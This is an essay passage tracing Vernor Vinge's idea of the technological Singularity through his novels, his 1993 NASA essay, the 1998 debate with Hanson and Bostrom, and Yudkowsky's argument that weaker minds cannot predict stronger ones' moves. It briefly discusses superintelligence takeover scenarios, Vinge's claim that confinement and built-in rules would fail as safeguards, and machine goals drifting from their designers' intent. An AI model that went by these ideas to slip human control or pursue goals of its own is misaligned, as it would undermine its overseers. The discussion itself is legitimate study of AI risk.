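The main character, a detective named Wil Brierson, investigates a murder and the disappearance of humanity. Somebody has tampered with the Korolevs' computers so that Marta stays behind when everyone else jumps forward in time, and she dies alone on a deserted Earth. Brierson questions the seven people who had the technology to do it and asks each of them what they think became of humanity. He solves the murder. The killer is human, with human motives, and makes a mistake when he thinks Brierson is getting close. Brierson's skill doesn't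 help him explain the disappearance, because a detective reasons from traces back to what somebody wanted, and nobody can say what the missing people wanted.

Vinge also makes much use of the period leading up to the event. The survivors left the world at different dates, and those who left later have far better equipment. Even a small difference in dates matters. Ramshackle Vampire gives the example of a group from the early 23rd century that has learned to distill antimatter from the sun and is trying to build a time machine. A slightly more intelligent group from two years later finds these projects boring.

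That detail fits poorly with the black hole comparison of 1983. In the novel, understanding declines gradually rather than ending at a single boundary. Someone from 2100 can follow the people of 2150 with some effort, those of 2200 with a lot of effort, and the last ones hardly at all. Vinge can write all of these characters because each is only a little beyond the one before. The people who vanished, whom he couldn't write, never appear, so he doesn't have to invent any of their decisions.

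Arthur C. Clarke had ended his novel *Childhood's End* with a similar transformation of humanity. Ramshackle Vampire observes that Vinge puts the transformation before the story begins. This makes his characters' ignorance much easier to accept. They missed the event, so they naturally can't describe it, and Vinge never has to explain why a witness would fail to understand it.

The Korolevs nevertheless want to rebuild civilization until it produces another Singularity. They can't describe what that would lead to, but they are guessing that the missing billions went somewhere better. If the people who suspect aliens are right, the plan may only bring the aliens back.

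### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

If other civilizations pass through the same change, the stars should be full of superhuman minds, but astronomers have seen no sign of them. Fermi's paradox is the puzzle of why the universe looks so empty. Vinge told Blaschke that he thought of it and the Singularity as almost "the dual of each other", one a mystery about distant space and the other about the near future. His novels follow the same pattern. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* remarks that *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime* solve the problem of the Singularity by splitting the world in time, while the later books split it in space.

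Soon after the 1987 note, over the Christmas break of 1987–88, Vinge wrote "The Blabber", a novella set in a galaxy where the laws of physics vary from place to place. In *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again*, the reviewer Brown (2017) calls this setting Vinge's solution to the dilemma that his own best guesses about the future led to a world that could not be described. The novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* followed in 1992.

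In both, how intelligent anything can be depends on its distance from the center of the galaxy. Vinge calls the regions with different limits the Zones of Thought.

| Zone | Where it lies | What can exist there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic center | Only minimal intelligence, well below human |
| Slow Zone | Next outward; contains Earth | Human minds, but no true artificial intelligence and nothing faster than light |
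| Beyond | Farther out | Machines as intelligent as people, and travel faster than light |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, called Powers |

Vinge called the Zones a "gimmick" and told Blaschke that they gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". In the column, only a war could hold technology back long enough. With the Zones, he could write about starships, aliens and an interstellar civilization tens of thousands of years old, and physics would keep the machines from becoming too clever for him to describe. When a civilization in the Beyond produces superhuman minds, they move out to the Transcend, and the people they leave behind can still have adventures.

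Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), takes the galaxy's division into Zones to be the work of superhuman beings, and says that the story's humans and aliens have many guesses about the reason but no answer. In the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the characters live entirely inside the Slow Zone and don't know that other Zones exist. They have watched their computers stop improving and think this limit holds throughout the universe, though readers of both novels know it is local. Vinge told Salon that the book shows what things would be like "if the technological optimists are not right".

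According to a review in Strange Horizons, the concerns of the distant Powers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* are mostly incomprehensible to lesser minds, but now and then a Power turns its attention back to the rest of the galaxy. The plot begins when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open a very old archive and wake the Blight, a malignant superhuman intelligence. One ship escapes with a group of children and something that may be able to stop the Blight, and crashes on a planet whose inhabitants are at about the level of medieval Europe.

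So Vinge had to write a superhuman character, or at least its actions. The Blight takes over civilizations, spreads propaganda, destroys a communications hub and sends a fleet after the ship on its way to rescue the children. A human conqueror with enough power might do any of these things. As with Odd John's plan to get rich, this is presumably why the author could think of them. Readers can follow the war because they know what the Blight wants, even though Vinge gives them almost no idea how it thinks.

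Slashdot's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a review of an edition that includes Vinge's working notes, complains that the aliens, the Powers and even the Blight have, with one or two exceptions, "altogether too human a viewpoint". The story offers a partial excuse for the Powers. Most have no interest in lesser minds, so the few that people meet have some reason to deal with them and may well be the easiest to understand. The excuse is weaker for the Blight, which has every reason to do something that no human general would expect, but an author can't show readers such a move without thinking of it first.

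Vinge used a human go-between to show a Power more closely. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, his introduction to the annotated edition, he recalls that the half of the plot involving Ravna, the librarian who sets out to rescue the children, was enormously difficult. In his first draft she was a secret agent, and her companion was an alien called Yrdnalf Scrubscooey. He wrote as far as the fall of the communications hub before deciding that this version was unacceptably weak.

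Vinge replaced the alien with Pham Nuwen, a man from the Slow Zone whom a Power called Old One has put together from the remains of a wrecked starship. Old One uses Pham as a sort of terminal and speaks to Ravna through him. Vinge says that Pham gave him "a direct witness" on the nature of the Powers, as well as a romance he felt able to describe. Pham is a go-between, like the journalist who narrates *Odd John*.

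The notes also show how much thought Vinge put into characters who appear to think quickly. About a quarter of the manuscript consisted of his comments to himself, which the ordinary edition leaves out. He tagged many of them so that he could search for them. "RETRO" marked changes he had found he needed to make earlier in the story. Planting the solution in an earlier chapter is the first device in Yudkowsky's guide, and Vinge used it often enough to need a label for it.

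Ravna and Pham defeat the Blight with a device called the Countermeasure, which the children's ship carries, rather than by outwitting it. Superhuman minds in the archive had plotted to help the researchers, and before the Blight kills Old One, that Power gives Pham the information he will need to use the device. The Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, and the Blight dies because it can't exist there. Trillions of other beings also die because their civilizations relied on machines that no longer work. Pham dies too. He devised no part of the plan, and Vinge never had to explain how the Countermeasure moves the Zones.

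## 1993 to 1998: the NASA essay and what Vinge meant by "unknowable"

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Because the essay was about the real future, he could not keep superhuman minds at a distance by changing the laws of physics, as he could in his novels. Ten years earlier, his *Omni* column had claimed in a few sentences that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and would not understand what followed. The essay argues for both claims, with much more on why such minds would arrive than on why nobody could understand the result.

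Vinge names four ways superhuman intelligence might come about. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than any human. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single intelligent entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Having four routes made Vinge more confident, because only one of them has to work. But he also says that the first three depend on better computer hardware, so the routes could fail together. In comments he added in 2003, which appear in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he noted that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

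Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a forecast he based largely on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast that always lies thirty years ahead can never turn out wrong, so Vinge gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

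The trend doesn't show how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reports that participants in an August 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. Closing the smaller gap would take ten doublings of computer power, and closing the larger one about thirty-three. Vinge thought the Singularity might never happen if the larger figure was right. In that case, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly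 complex work of designing it.

Vinge next argues that progress would speed up once superhuman minds were in charge of it. Natural selection tests a design by whether animals live or die, which takes generations. People can imagine an action and reject it if they see it would end badly, which Vinge calls running a simulation in one's head. This lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than a brain would bring a similar jump in speed, and they could also create still more intelligent machines in even less time. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

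From there Vinge concludes that "our models must be discarded", without spelling out the step in between. Faster progress would leave people behind, but it would not by itself make their models useless, because they could still study what had happened and catch up later. The missing step seems to be his comparison with animals. He thinks we are about to enter a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals, and nothing an ape could learn from other apes would help it foresee a stock exchange.

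### Von Neumann, Good and the opaque wall

Vinge distinguishes his idea from simple acceleration when he discusses his predecessors. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design early computers, had used the word "singularity" in a conversation that his friend Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. Ulam wrote that they discussed how technology kept advancing faster and faster, as if towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge quotes the passage but thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

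I. J. Good came closer. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He also thought it would be the last invention they needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

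Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but not that people would keep using the machine for their own purposes. He wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. He had not read Good very closely in 1993. When he went back to Good's article for his 2003 comments, he found it "even more insightful" than the passage he had quoted, and discovered that Good had already proposed chess teams of humans and computers, as Vinge himself later did.

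Good's reasoning explains how machines could leave people far behind, but it includes no claim that people would be unable to predict what the machines did next. On that question, Vinge drew on the experience of hard science fiction writers like himself, who he says felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put superhuman beings millions of years ahead, as Stapledon did, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to post-human beings, as a galactic empire might once have.

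Vinge treats the wall as an early symptom that other people would notice later. Comic book writers had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. But the writers' trouble is weak support for the argument as a whole. A novelist who runs into the wall has already assumed that technology will produce superhuman minds within a few decades, so the experience can't be evidence that it will. It is better evidence about what follows if it does, since these writers tried hard to imagine the details and gave up, though it shows only that they failed.

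Vinge doesn't mention Campbell's letter in the NASA essay, although his list of sources includes both "Bookworm, Run!" and the *Omni* column. He also leaves out the prediction argument, so the essay describes writers as stuck without explaining why an author can't write a character much smarter than the author.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. A strongly superhuman mind is better in kind. Vinge admits that it is hard to describe such a mind precisely, but he thinks the difference is profound.

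He explains it by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubts that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight, presumably because the dog would still think only a dog's thoughts. The dog in his 1987 note had all the evidence it needed, and this one also has all the time it needs. He allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

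The example makes it plausible that minds can differ in more than speed, but it doesn't show that any possible mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's. There might be many levels above the human one, or humans might already have the most important abilities and lack only speed and memory. Vinge assumes there is at least one higher level, and five years later this assumption became one of the main points in dispute.

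People trying to predict a weakly superhuman mind would mostly be short of time. If they had a record of its thoughts and enough centuries to study it, they could follow every step, much as Wiener supposed that programmers might eventually understand a machine that had worked too fast for them to keep up with. Even unlimited time might not be enough to understand a strongly superhuman mind.

Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses about the world after the Singularity. He doesn't argue for this directly, but the essay suggests a reason. He says a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thinking, and he claims that a mind that never grows would look like a repeating tape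 loop after a few thousand. So the weak kind would be a short stage on the way to something else. But this depends heavily on the figure of a million. A mind that ran a hundred times faster than ours would need decades of outside time to live through a few thousand years, during which it could do a great deal.

### Forecasts about an unknowable world

If the world after the Singularity were completely unknowable, no guess about it would be better than any other, and recommending one kind of superhumanity as the better guide would be pointless. Vinge makes many other forecasts, including that competition will make the Singularity unstoppable, that machines will take over more and more skilled work, and that humanity may become extinct. These forecasts rest on different grounds, and some fit much better than others with his claim that people cannot know what comes next.

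Several of the essay's claims depend on human incentives. Every advance in automation brings some economic, military or even artistic advantage, so Vinge thinks a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expects the work to continue even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it. He also expects confinement and built-in rules to fail as safeguards, in part because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Programs had already relieved people of low-level drudgery, and he predicts that as they take on higher-level work, a shrinking elite will do the productive work that remains.

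These forecasts are about companies, armies and governments during the approach to the Singularity, when people still make the decisions, so the ordinary methods of economics and history apply. Vinge doesn't contradict himself by making them, because they require no insight into a superhuman mind. They could still be wrong. For instance, he assumes that no ban could ever cover everyone.

Vinge bases other forecasts on how people treat animals. He writes that human extinction is possible but may not be the scariest outcome. Superhuman minds might still use minds of about human ability, as people use animals, and these lesser minds might be the closest thing left to human beings. The superhuman minds might use some of them only to process signals, and give others a single-minded devotion to their task that today would put a person in a mental hospital.

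These passages describe the world after the Singularity, but Vinge offers them as possibilities. The analogy with animals could hardly support a firmer claim, because people have driven some animals extinct, eaten others and kept others as pets. Even if we were sure that superhuman minds would treat us as we treat animals, we would not know which kind of treatment to expect. Vinge also gives a reason to doubt the comparison. He says that humans see competition as deadly because of millions of years of evolution, and that a creature built from scratch might be far more benign than one that started from "fang and talon".

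A third group comes from general features of minds, and this group does conflict with unknowability. Vinge says that a mind must grow if it is to live indefinitely, and that once it has grown enough it may have little fellow feeling for what it originally was. In an interview with Wired magazine, Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, he compared the original self to a thimble of indigo dye. The dye still looks blue in a bathtub of water, and some of the blue is visible in a swimming pool, but eventually, he said, it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic.

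Vinge also forecasts that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He concludes that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with only slow links between them.

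Vinge calls these minds unknowable, but he describes them in fairly specific terms. Parts of the description are reasonable, since a mind that runs on computers could presumably copy itself and use fast connections, whatever else was true of it. Other parts are shakier. A mind with a fixed number of possible states must eventually return to an earlier one, but a human brain has so many possible states that this doesn't support a figure of a few thousand years. Even if all these claims are correct, we can't infer from them what these minds would want or what they would do on a given day.

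Vinge could have removed most of the conflict by saying that people can know some general facts about superhuman minds without being able to predict their particular actions. He comes close when he asks what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the Singularity and replies that he has only analogies to point to, but he never draws the distinction. In the Wired interview he instead said that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

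He also wanted people to influence the outcome. He wrote that we start the process, and even the largest avalanche begins with something small, so we have some freedom to choose the initial conditions. He conceded that it might not be clear which nudge was right, but it could never be clear if the aftermath were completely unknowable.

### Revisions and the date range

Stewart Brand, who was guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, asked Vinge for an article about his current views on the Singularity. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject, and he later sent a revised version. In his introduction to the article, Brand explains that the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. Brand could not think of another technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

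The magazine printed a shorter version in winter 1993 as Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*. It follows the same line of argument but omits the abstract, which said that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. It also omits a passage on what Vinge calls Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the advice to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

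Some of the smaller changes affect the meaning. In the NASA version we must discard "our models", and in the magazine "our old models". The word "old" leaves room for new models, as Vinge's 1987 note had, though he or an editor may have added it for rhythm. The magazine version also omits the remark about rewiring the dog, so the difference between the two kinds of superhumanity looks more absolute than Vinge had allowed. In the NASA version, "most" speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, while in the magazine "many speculations" do.

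The annotated version mostly follows the magazine's wording, so it has "old models" and no rewired dog, but it restores Good's rule. Vinge's comments from 2003 appear within the text. In one, he says the date range of 2005 to 2030 still seemed reasonable to him.

In another comment he says that the original essay missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that software might never make full use of the hardware. He offers a half-serious law to this effect, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years.) Under the Counterpoint, the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would add the same amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in what computers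 could do. If ten doublings took software from 0 to 10 on some scale of effectiveness, ten more would take it to 20, although the hardware would by then be about a million times as powerful as at the start.

In the 2003 comments, Vinge also distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes decades or more than a century. He thought planning would be very hard in a hard takeoff and much more practical in a soft one. So the loss of foresight depends partly on speed, which the comparison with a black hole had not suggested. During a soft takeoff, people could see each stage before the next one began, like the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* who left the world at different dates.

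Vinge never withdrew his dates, and he kept to the same schedule in notes for a talk at a conference on applied artificial intelligence (Vinge, 2010). As of December 2026, the range has four years left. It always allowed a little more time than the abstract, whose thirty years ended in 2023. He allowed even more time in Wired in 1995. When Kelly offered him a round trip in time, he chose to go fifty years ahead, because by then either the Singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it couldn't.

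### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought people often talked about the Singularity without examining it closely. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and Vinge replied to the thirteen who did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members were enthusiastic about technologies that might transform human life.

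Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. This time, he noticed that the most common objection was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a very strong claim. It implies that nobody has, or can get, any knowledge of the world after the Singularity. If that were so, people would have no reason to try to bring the Singularity about in one way rather than another, since they could not tell what difference it would make. Bostrom thought it was fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. He thought it was also fairly safe to predict that if many independent agents were competing, some of their behavior would follow from economic rationality. For example, an agent that wasted energy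 when energy was scarce would lose ground to one that didn't, and an observer could expect this without understanding what either wanted the energy for.

Selection supports a similar prediction. If superhuman minds can copy themselves, the copies resemble the originals, and there isn't room for all of them, then the kinds that copy themselves most successfully will become more common, whatever they think about. Hal Finney, a programmer on the email list, suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be something people could still rely on. He compared people with insects. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is quite a good model for its purposes.

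Predictions based on selection and on markets both require competition, and would fail if a single mind took control and prevented rivals from arising. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents, so he proposed asking instead what values the first superintelligence would have. Its makers would choose those values, and it would be powerful enough to make the world fit them, so someone who knew the makers' values could roughly predict the outcome.

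This works only if the makers give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake. He also saw that people might learn little from knowing the goal. If a superintelligence's goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, nobody today could work out what physical arrangement would achieve that, or imagine how the pleasure would feel.

Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison, which held that people would understand post-human minds no better than a goldfish understands people. He replied that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything, not because we are so far above it. Human beings can think abstractly, and language lets them express a practically unlimited range of ideas. In the theory of computation there is a similarly sharp line between restricted machines and general ones, and a slow general machine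 can carry out any calculation that a fast one can if it has enough time and memory. Hanson thought people had already crossed the corresponding line, so they could grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own, and groups of people could manage what no individual could. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict, with no point beyond which prediction was impossible.

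Hanson's argument is a good answer to the dog and goldfish comparisons, because it gives a reason to think that the gap between animals and people won't recur between people and smarter minds. It is weaker against the claim that people can't predict particular actions. A person could in principle follow the calculation by which Deep Blue chose a move, but nobody lives long enough to finish it. Hanson was defending only a general understanding of such minds, and his argument is strong enough for that.

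Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He still found what he called the mild form of the claim very credible. In this form, a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, which would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He continued to favor the strong form, in which superhuman minds really are unknowable, but said that a view like Hanson's had come to seem more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

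Vinge even described a superhuman mind that people might understand fairly well. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than ours that made decisions using the results of vast amounts of unconscious work, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might find its aims and conversation quite familiar but still have no idea how it arrived at its answers.

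Vinge also explained that he had used the word "singularity" partly to convey a horizon for prediction, a point where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He had never meant that anything would become infinite. This explanation is close to his 1987 note and far from "completely unknowable", because it allows that a description is still possible.

Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping intelligent people from thinking about the future beyond a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge didn't explicitly rebuke them, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the takeoff was soft, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

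Vinge included with his reply a piece of this speculation, a short essay he had written for the 1996 British national science fiction convention. He introduced it, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He writes that the post-human era is "in a sense" beyond human knowing, since the main players would be like gods compared with us, but he goes on to describe it. He says people fear it because they think of how humans treat animals, and that bacteria and business corporations are better guides. Bacteria of very different kinds exchange genetic material, so even the losers in a competition often contribute something to later solutions. Corporations grow, shrink and merge, and when one fails, its employees usually survive and take what they know elsewhere. Superhuman minds in a worldwide network might compete in the same way, joining together for a hard problem and splitting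 up afterwards.

The comparison with animals in the 1993 essay suggests extinction or servitude, while the comparison with bacteria suggests a world in which almost nothing is lost. Vinge preferred the bacteria, chiefly because he thought minds on a fast network would have weaker boundaries between them. But a method whose answers vary so much with the choice of creature can do little more than produce possibilities. Vinge held roughly this view himself, and told the discussants that his conjectures were not consistent with one another and that this was natural for scenarios.

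On 7 September, Hanson wrote to the email list that he accepted Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he did not see why Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

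Hanson took Vinge's argument about simulations to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and he raised two problems. Progress had become much faster over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains had not, and computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers might not yet be powerful enough to contribute significantly. That is possible, but then the historical record could not have supported Vinge's forecast in 1998, because nothing had yet crossed the threshold.

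Vinge kept the stronger language. In 2010 he thought people had learned no more about what the world would be like after the Singularity, because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He was more hopeful about the period leading up to it.

Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen commentators in 1998, had argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this and therefore ought to be careful. He said that many successful ideologies had won people over with the same combination, whether or not their claims were true.

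## 1996 to 2008: Yudkowsky separates predicting moves from predicting outcomes

Yudkowsky found Vinge's idea in a library book. Yudkowsky (1998) tells the story in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he posted on 7 September, the day after the email discussion of Vinge's idea opened. He had grown up hoping to copy his mind into a computer, walk through the worlds of his favorite science fiction and build his own planet. Then he read the sentence on page 47 of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that ends with the world passing beyond our understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

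The sentence comes from the 1987 note that also quotes Campbell's letter. In his message, Yudkowsky mentions only what Vinge said about history, and his own first writings on the subject were also about history. A few months after reading the note, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In his announcement of 18 November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) promised that the essay would drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. Vinge's note, by contrast, had left room for new models.

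Yudkowsky based this claim on a definition of smartness. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the essay's opening paragraph to a skeptic. That paragraph defines smartness by what someone finds obvious, what they find obvious in retrospect, what they can invent and what they can comprehend. These can differ a great deal in one person, since most people can follow proofs they could never have found. Yudkowsky compared the gap to the one between P and NP in the theory of computation. Roughly, P contains the problems whose answers a computer can find quickly, and NP contains those whose answers it can check quickly.

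He then imagined a mind that would find everything people can now invent obvious, and everything they can understand obvious in retrospect. It would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. A human brain could not hold this mind's basic concepts and could only simulate them through billions of years of work. He admitted he had thought of this in about thirty seconds. Even so, it is more of an argument than the black hole comparison, because it describes a way one mind could be beyond another's grasp.

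In the same message, Yudkowsky predicted that these incomprehensible beings would be ethical and would leave people alive. He argued that any mind that questioned all its goals would look for the meaning of life, and that if human lives had an objective meaning, such a mind would discover it. He was therefore forecasting what these minds would aim at while denying that anyone could understand how they think. He did not remark on the difference. By September 1998 he believed he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms.

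### Incomprehensible minds with possible goals

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expanded on his comment in Hanson's collection and gave two reasons why people could not understand the Singularity. The first, which he called the complexity barrier, was that some processes are too intricate for a human brain to grasp. The second, the simplicity barrier, was that a superhuman mind might rebuild everything from nothing instead of altering what it found. Most of what people take for granted depends on evolution, ordinary physical objects or competition between individuals. If those no longer mattered, reasoning from human life would have no basis. Hanson and Bostrom had hoped to base some predictions on competition, but Yudkowsky thought superhuman minds might not compete at all, or might compete in ways that looked nothing like human society.

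Yudkowsky concluded that superhuman minds would be beyond our comprehension "in the internal processes if not necessarily the external goals". He thought this exception for goals was improbable, as were his other caveats, and he ended by repeating the claim without them. Yet elsewhere in the essay he reduced humanity's fate to three yes-or-no questions about those goals: whether superhuman minds would still need atoms for anything, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value us, we would die. If they valued us and did not use force, we could carry on as we were until we chose to change. He even said he might bet that their behavior, as people saw it, would follow a few simple rules.

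Yudkowsky had no idea how to answer the three questions. Knowing what a machine's designers wanted would not have helped him much, because he doubted that the goals they gave it would last. He argued that as a mind became more intelligent, it would keep the goals it could justify and drop the arbitrary ones. He gave an 85% chance that this was certain beyond some level of intelligence, at least for machines that people could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that a superhuman mind would end up with goals that people had programmed into it.

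Yudkowsky's later work starts from outcomes. In his blog post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls noticing that human intelligence had something in common with natural selection and with a plot device from his own fiction. He came to call each of them an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An observer can recognize such a process by its outcomes, without following the steps that produce them.

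### The prediction argument

Yudkowsky (2008) makes the prediction argument in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a post of 24 October. He imagines playing chess against someone smarter than himself. If he could predict exactly where this opponent would move on each turn, he could make whatever move the opponent would make in his place. The argument, with its assumptions written out, runs as follows.

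1. The stronger player plays better than the weaker player.
2. Anyone who makes the stronger player's moves in every position plays as well as the stronger player.
3. The weaker player can make any legal move that he or she can name.
4. Therefore, the weaker player cannot correctly name the stronger player's move in every position.

Chess suits this argument because a move takes no skill to carry out once you know it. A tennis fan may know where a champion is about to serve and still be unable to hit the ball there, so predicting a better player does not make anyone as good. The argument also requires predictions for any position that might come up. Someone who has memorized one of Kasparov's games will not know what to play as soon as an opponent does something different.

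The argument does not work in reverse, so failing to predict someone's moves is no sign that they are cleverer than you. Yudkowsky points out that predicting an opponent's exact moves takes more than equal skill, because the predictor must also foresee the opponent's limitations and errors, which is "a problem of psychology, rather than chess". A perfect player would often fail to predict a beginner's blunders.

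### Four difficult cases

The argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because nobody can play better than a person who has learned to play perfectly. Even that person can't always predict a perfect opponent's next move. Every opening move leads to a draw if both sides then play correctly, so the opponent may start in any square. But the person still knows how to answer each opening and how the game will end.

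One reader of Yudkowsky's post mentioned that checkers has been solved, meaning that computers have worked out perfect play, and wondered whether people could understand the perfect games. No human has memorized perfect play, so a person playing against the computer is still the weaker player. The exception therefore covers only games that the person making the prediction has mastered.

A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle asked whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing its calculations on paper. We could in principle, though a single move would take thousands of years. But we could also play those moves ourselves, which would make us as good as Deep Blue against anyone willing to wait. The argument still holds, but "better" must mean better within the same time and with the same tools. The reader nearly made this point, granting that the principle might apply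 under time constraints.

The article applies the limit only to prediction "without machine aid". An engineer with a second copy of a chess program can usually get its moves in advance by running the copy. The engineer could also play as well as the original in a tournament by using the copy's moves. In both cases the copy chooses the moves, and the engineer need not understand them.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 exchange, had made a bolder claim. In Yudkowsky's account, Sullivan held that a human brain can understand any computation because it is a general-purpose computer and can simulate any computation, if necessary with "a very sharp pencil and a very large piece of paper". Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process whose output no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) internal states could produce. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup>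 synapses, the connections between its cells, so it could follow each small step but could never grasp the whole process. A dog might likewise learn to push the right tokens around without understanding the calculation.

Yudkowsky was right that getting an answer is different from understanding it. But he granted that a person with the pencil would eventually get the answer, so his argument leaves time as the only limit on prediction. He also said little about partial understanding. A process with no complete short description may still have a short one that is nearly right, or that covers the part someone cares about. Yudkowsky doubted that real superhuman minds would need anything so large, and thought they would more likely write short programs too dense for people to understand.

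The prediction argument is also compatible with probabilistic forecasts. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes himself as a very weak chess player who plays perhaps two games a year. He could still say that Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight, and that Kasparov would not allow a checkmate on the next move if he could avoid it. He was less sure that Kasparov would keep his queen safe from capture, because Kasparov might have a reason to sacrifice it.

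A forecaster can be uncertain and still be well calibrated, which means that the events he gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Someone who knows nothing about chess can be well calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a 1 in 37 chance, since exactly one of them will be played. A good forecast must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Yudkowsky compares two people who each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first is 90% sure of each answer and gets one wrong, while the second is 80% sure and gets two wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first knows more.

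A weaker player's forecast can distinguish quite well between the moves a master will make and the moves he won't, but not perfectly. If the move the weaker player thought most likely were always the one the master made, he could choose that move every time and play as well as the master. So his top prediction must be wrong in some positions, however sensible his probabilities are.

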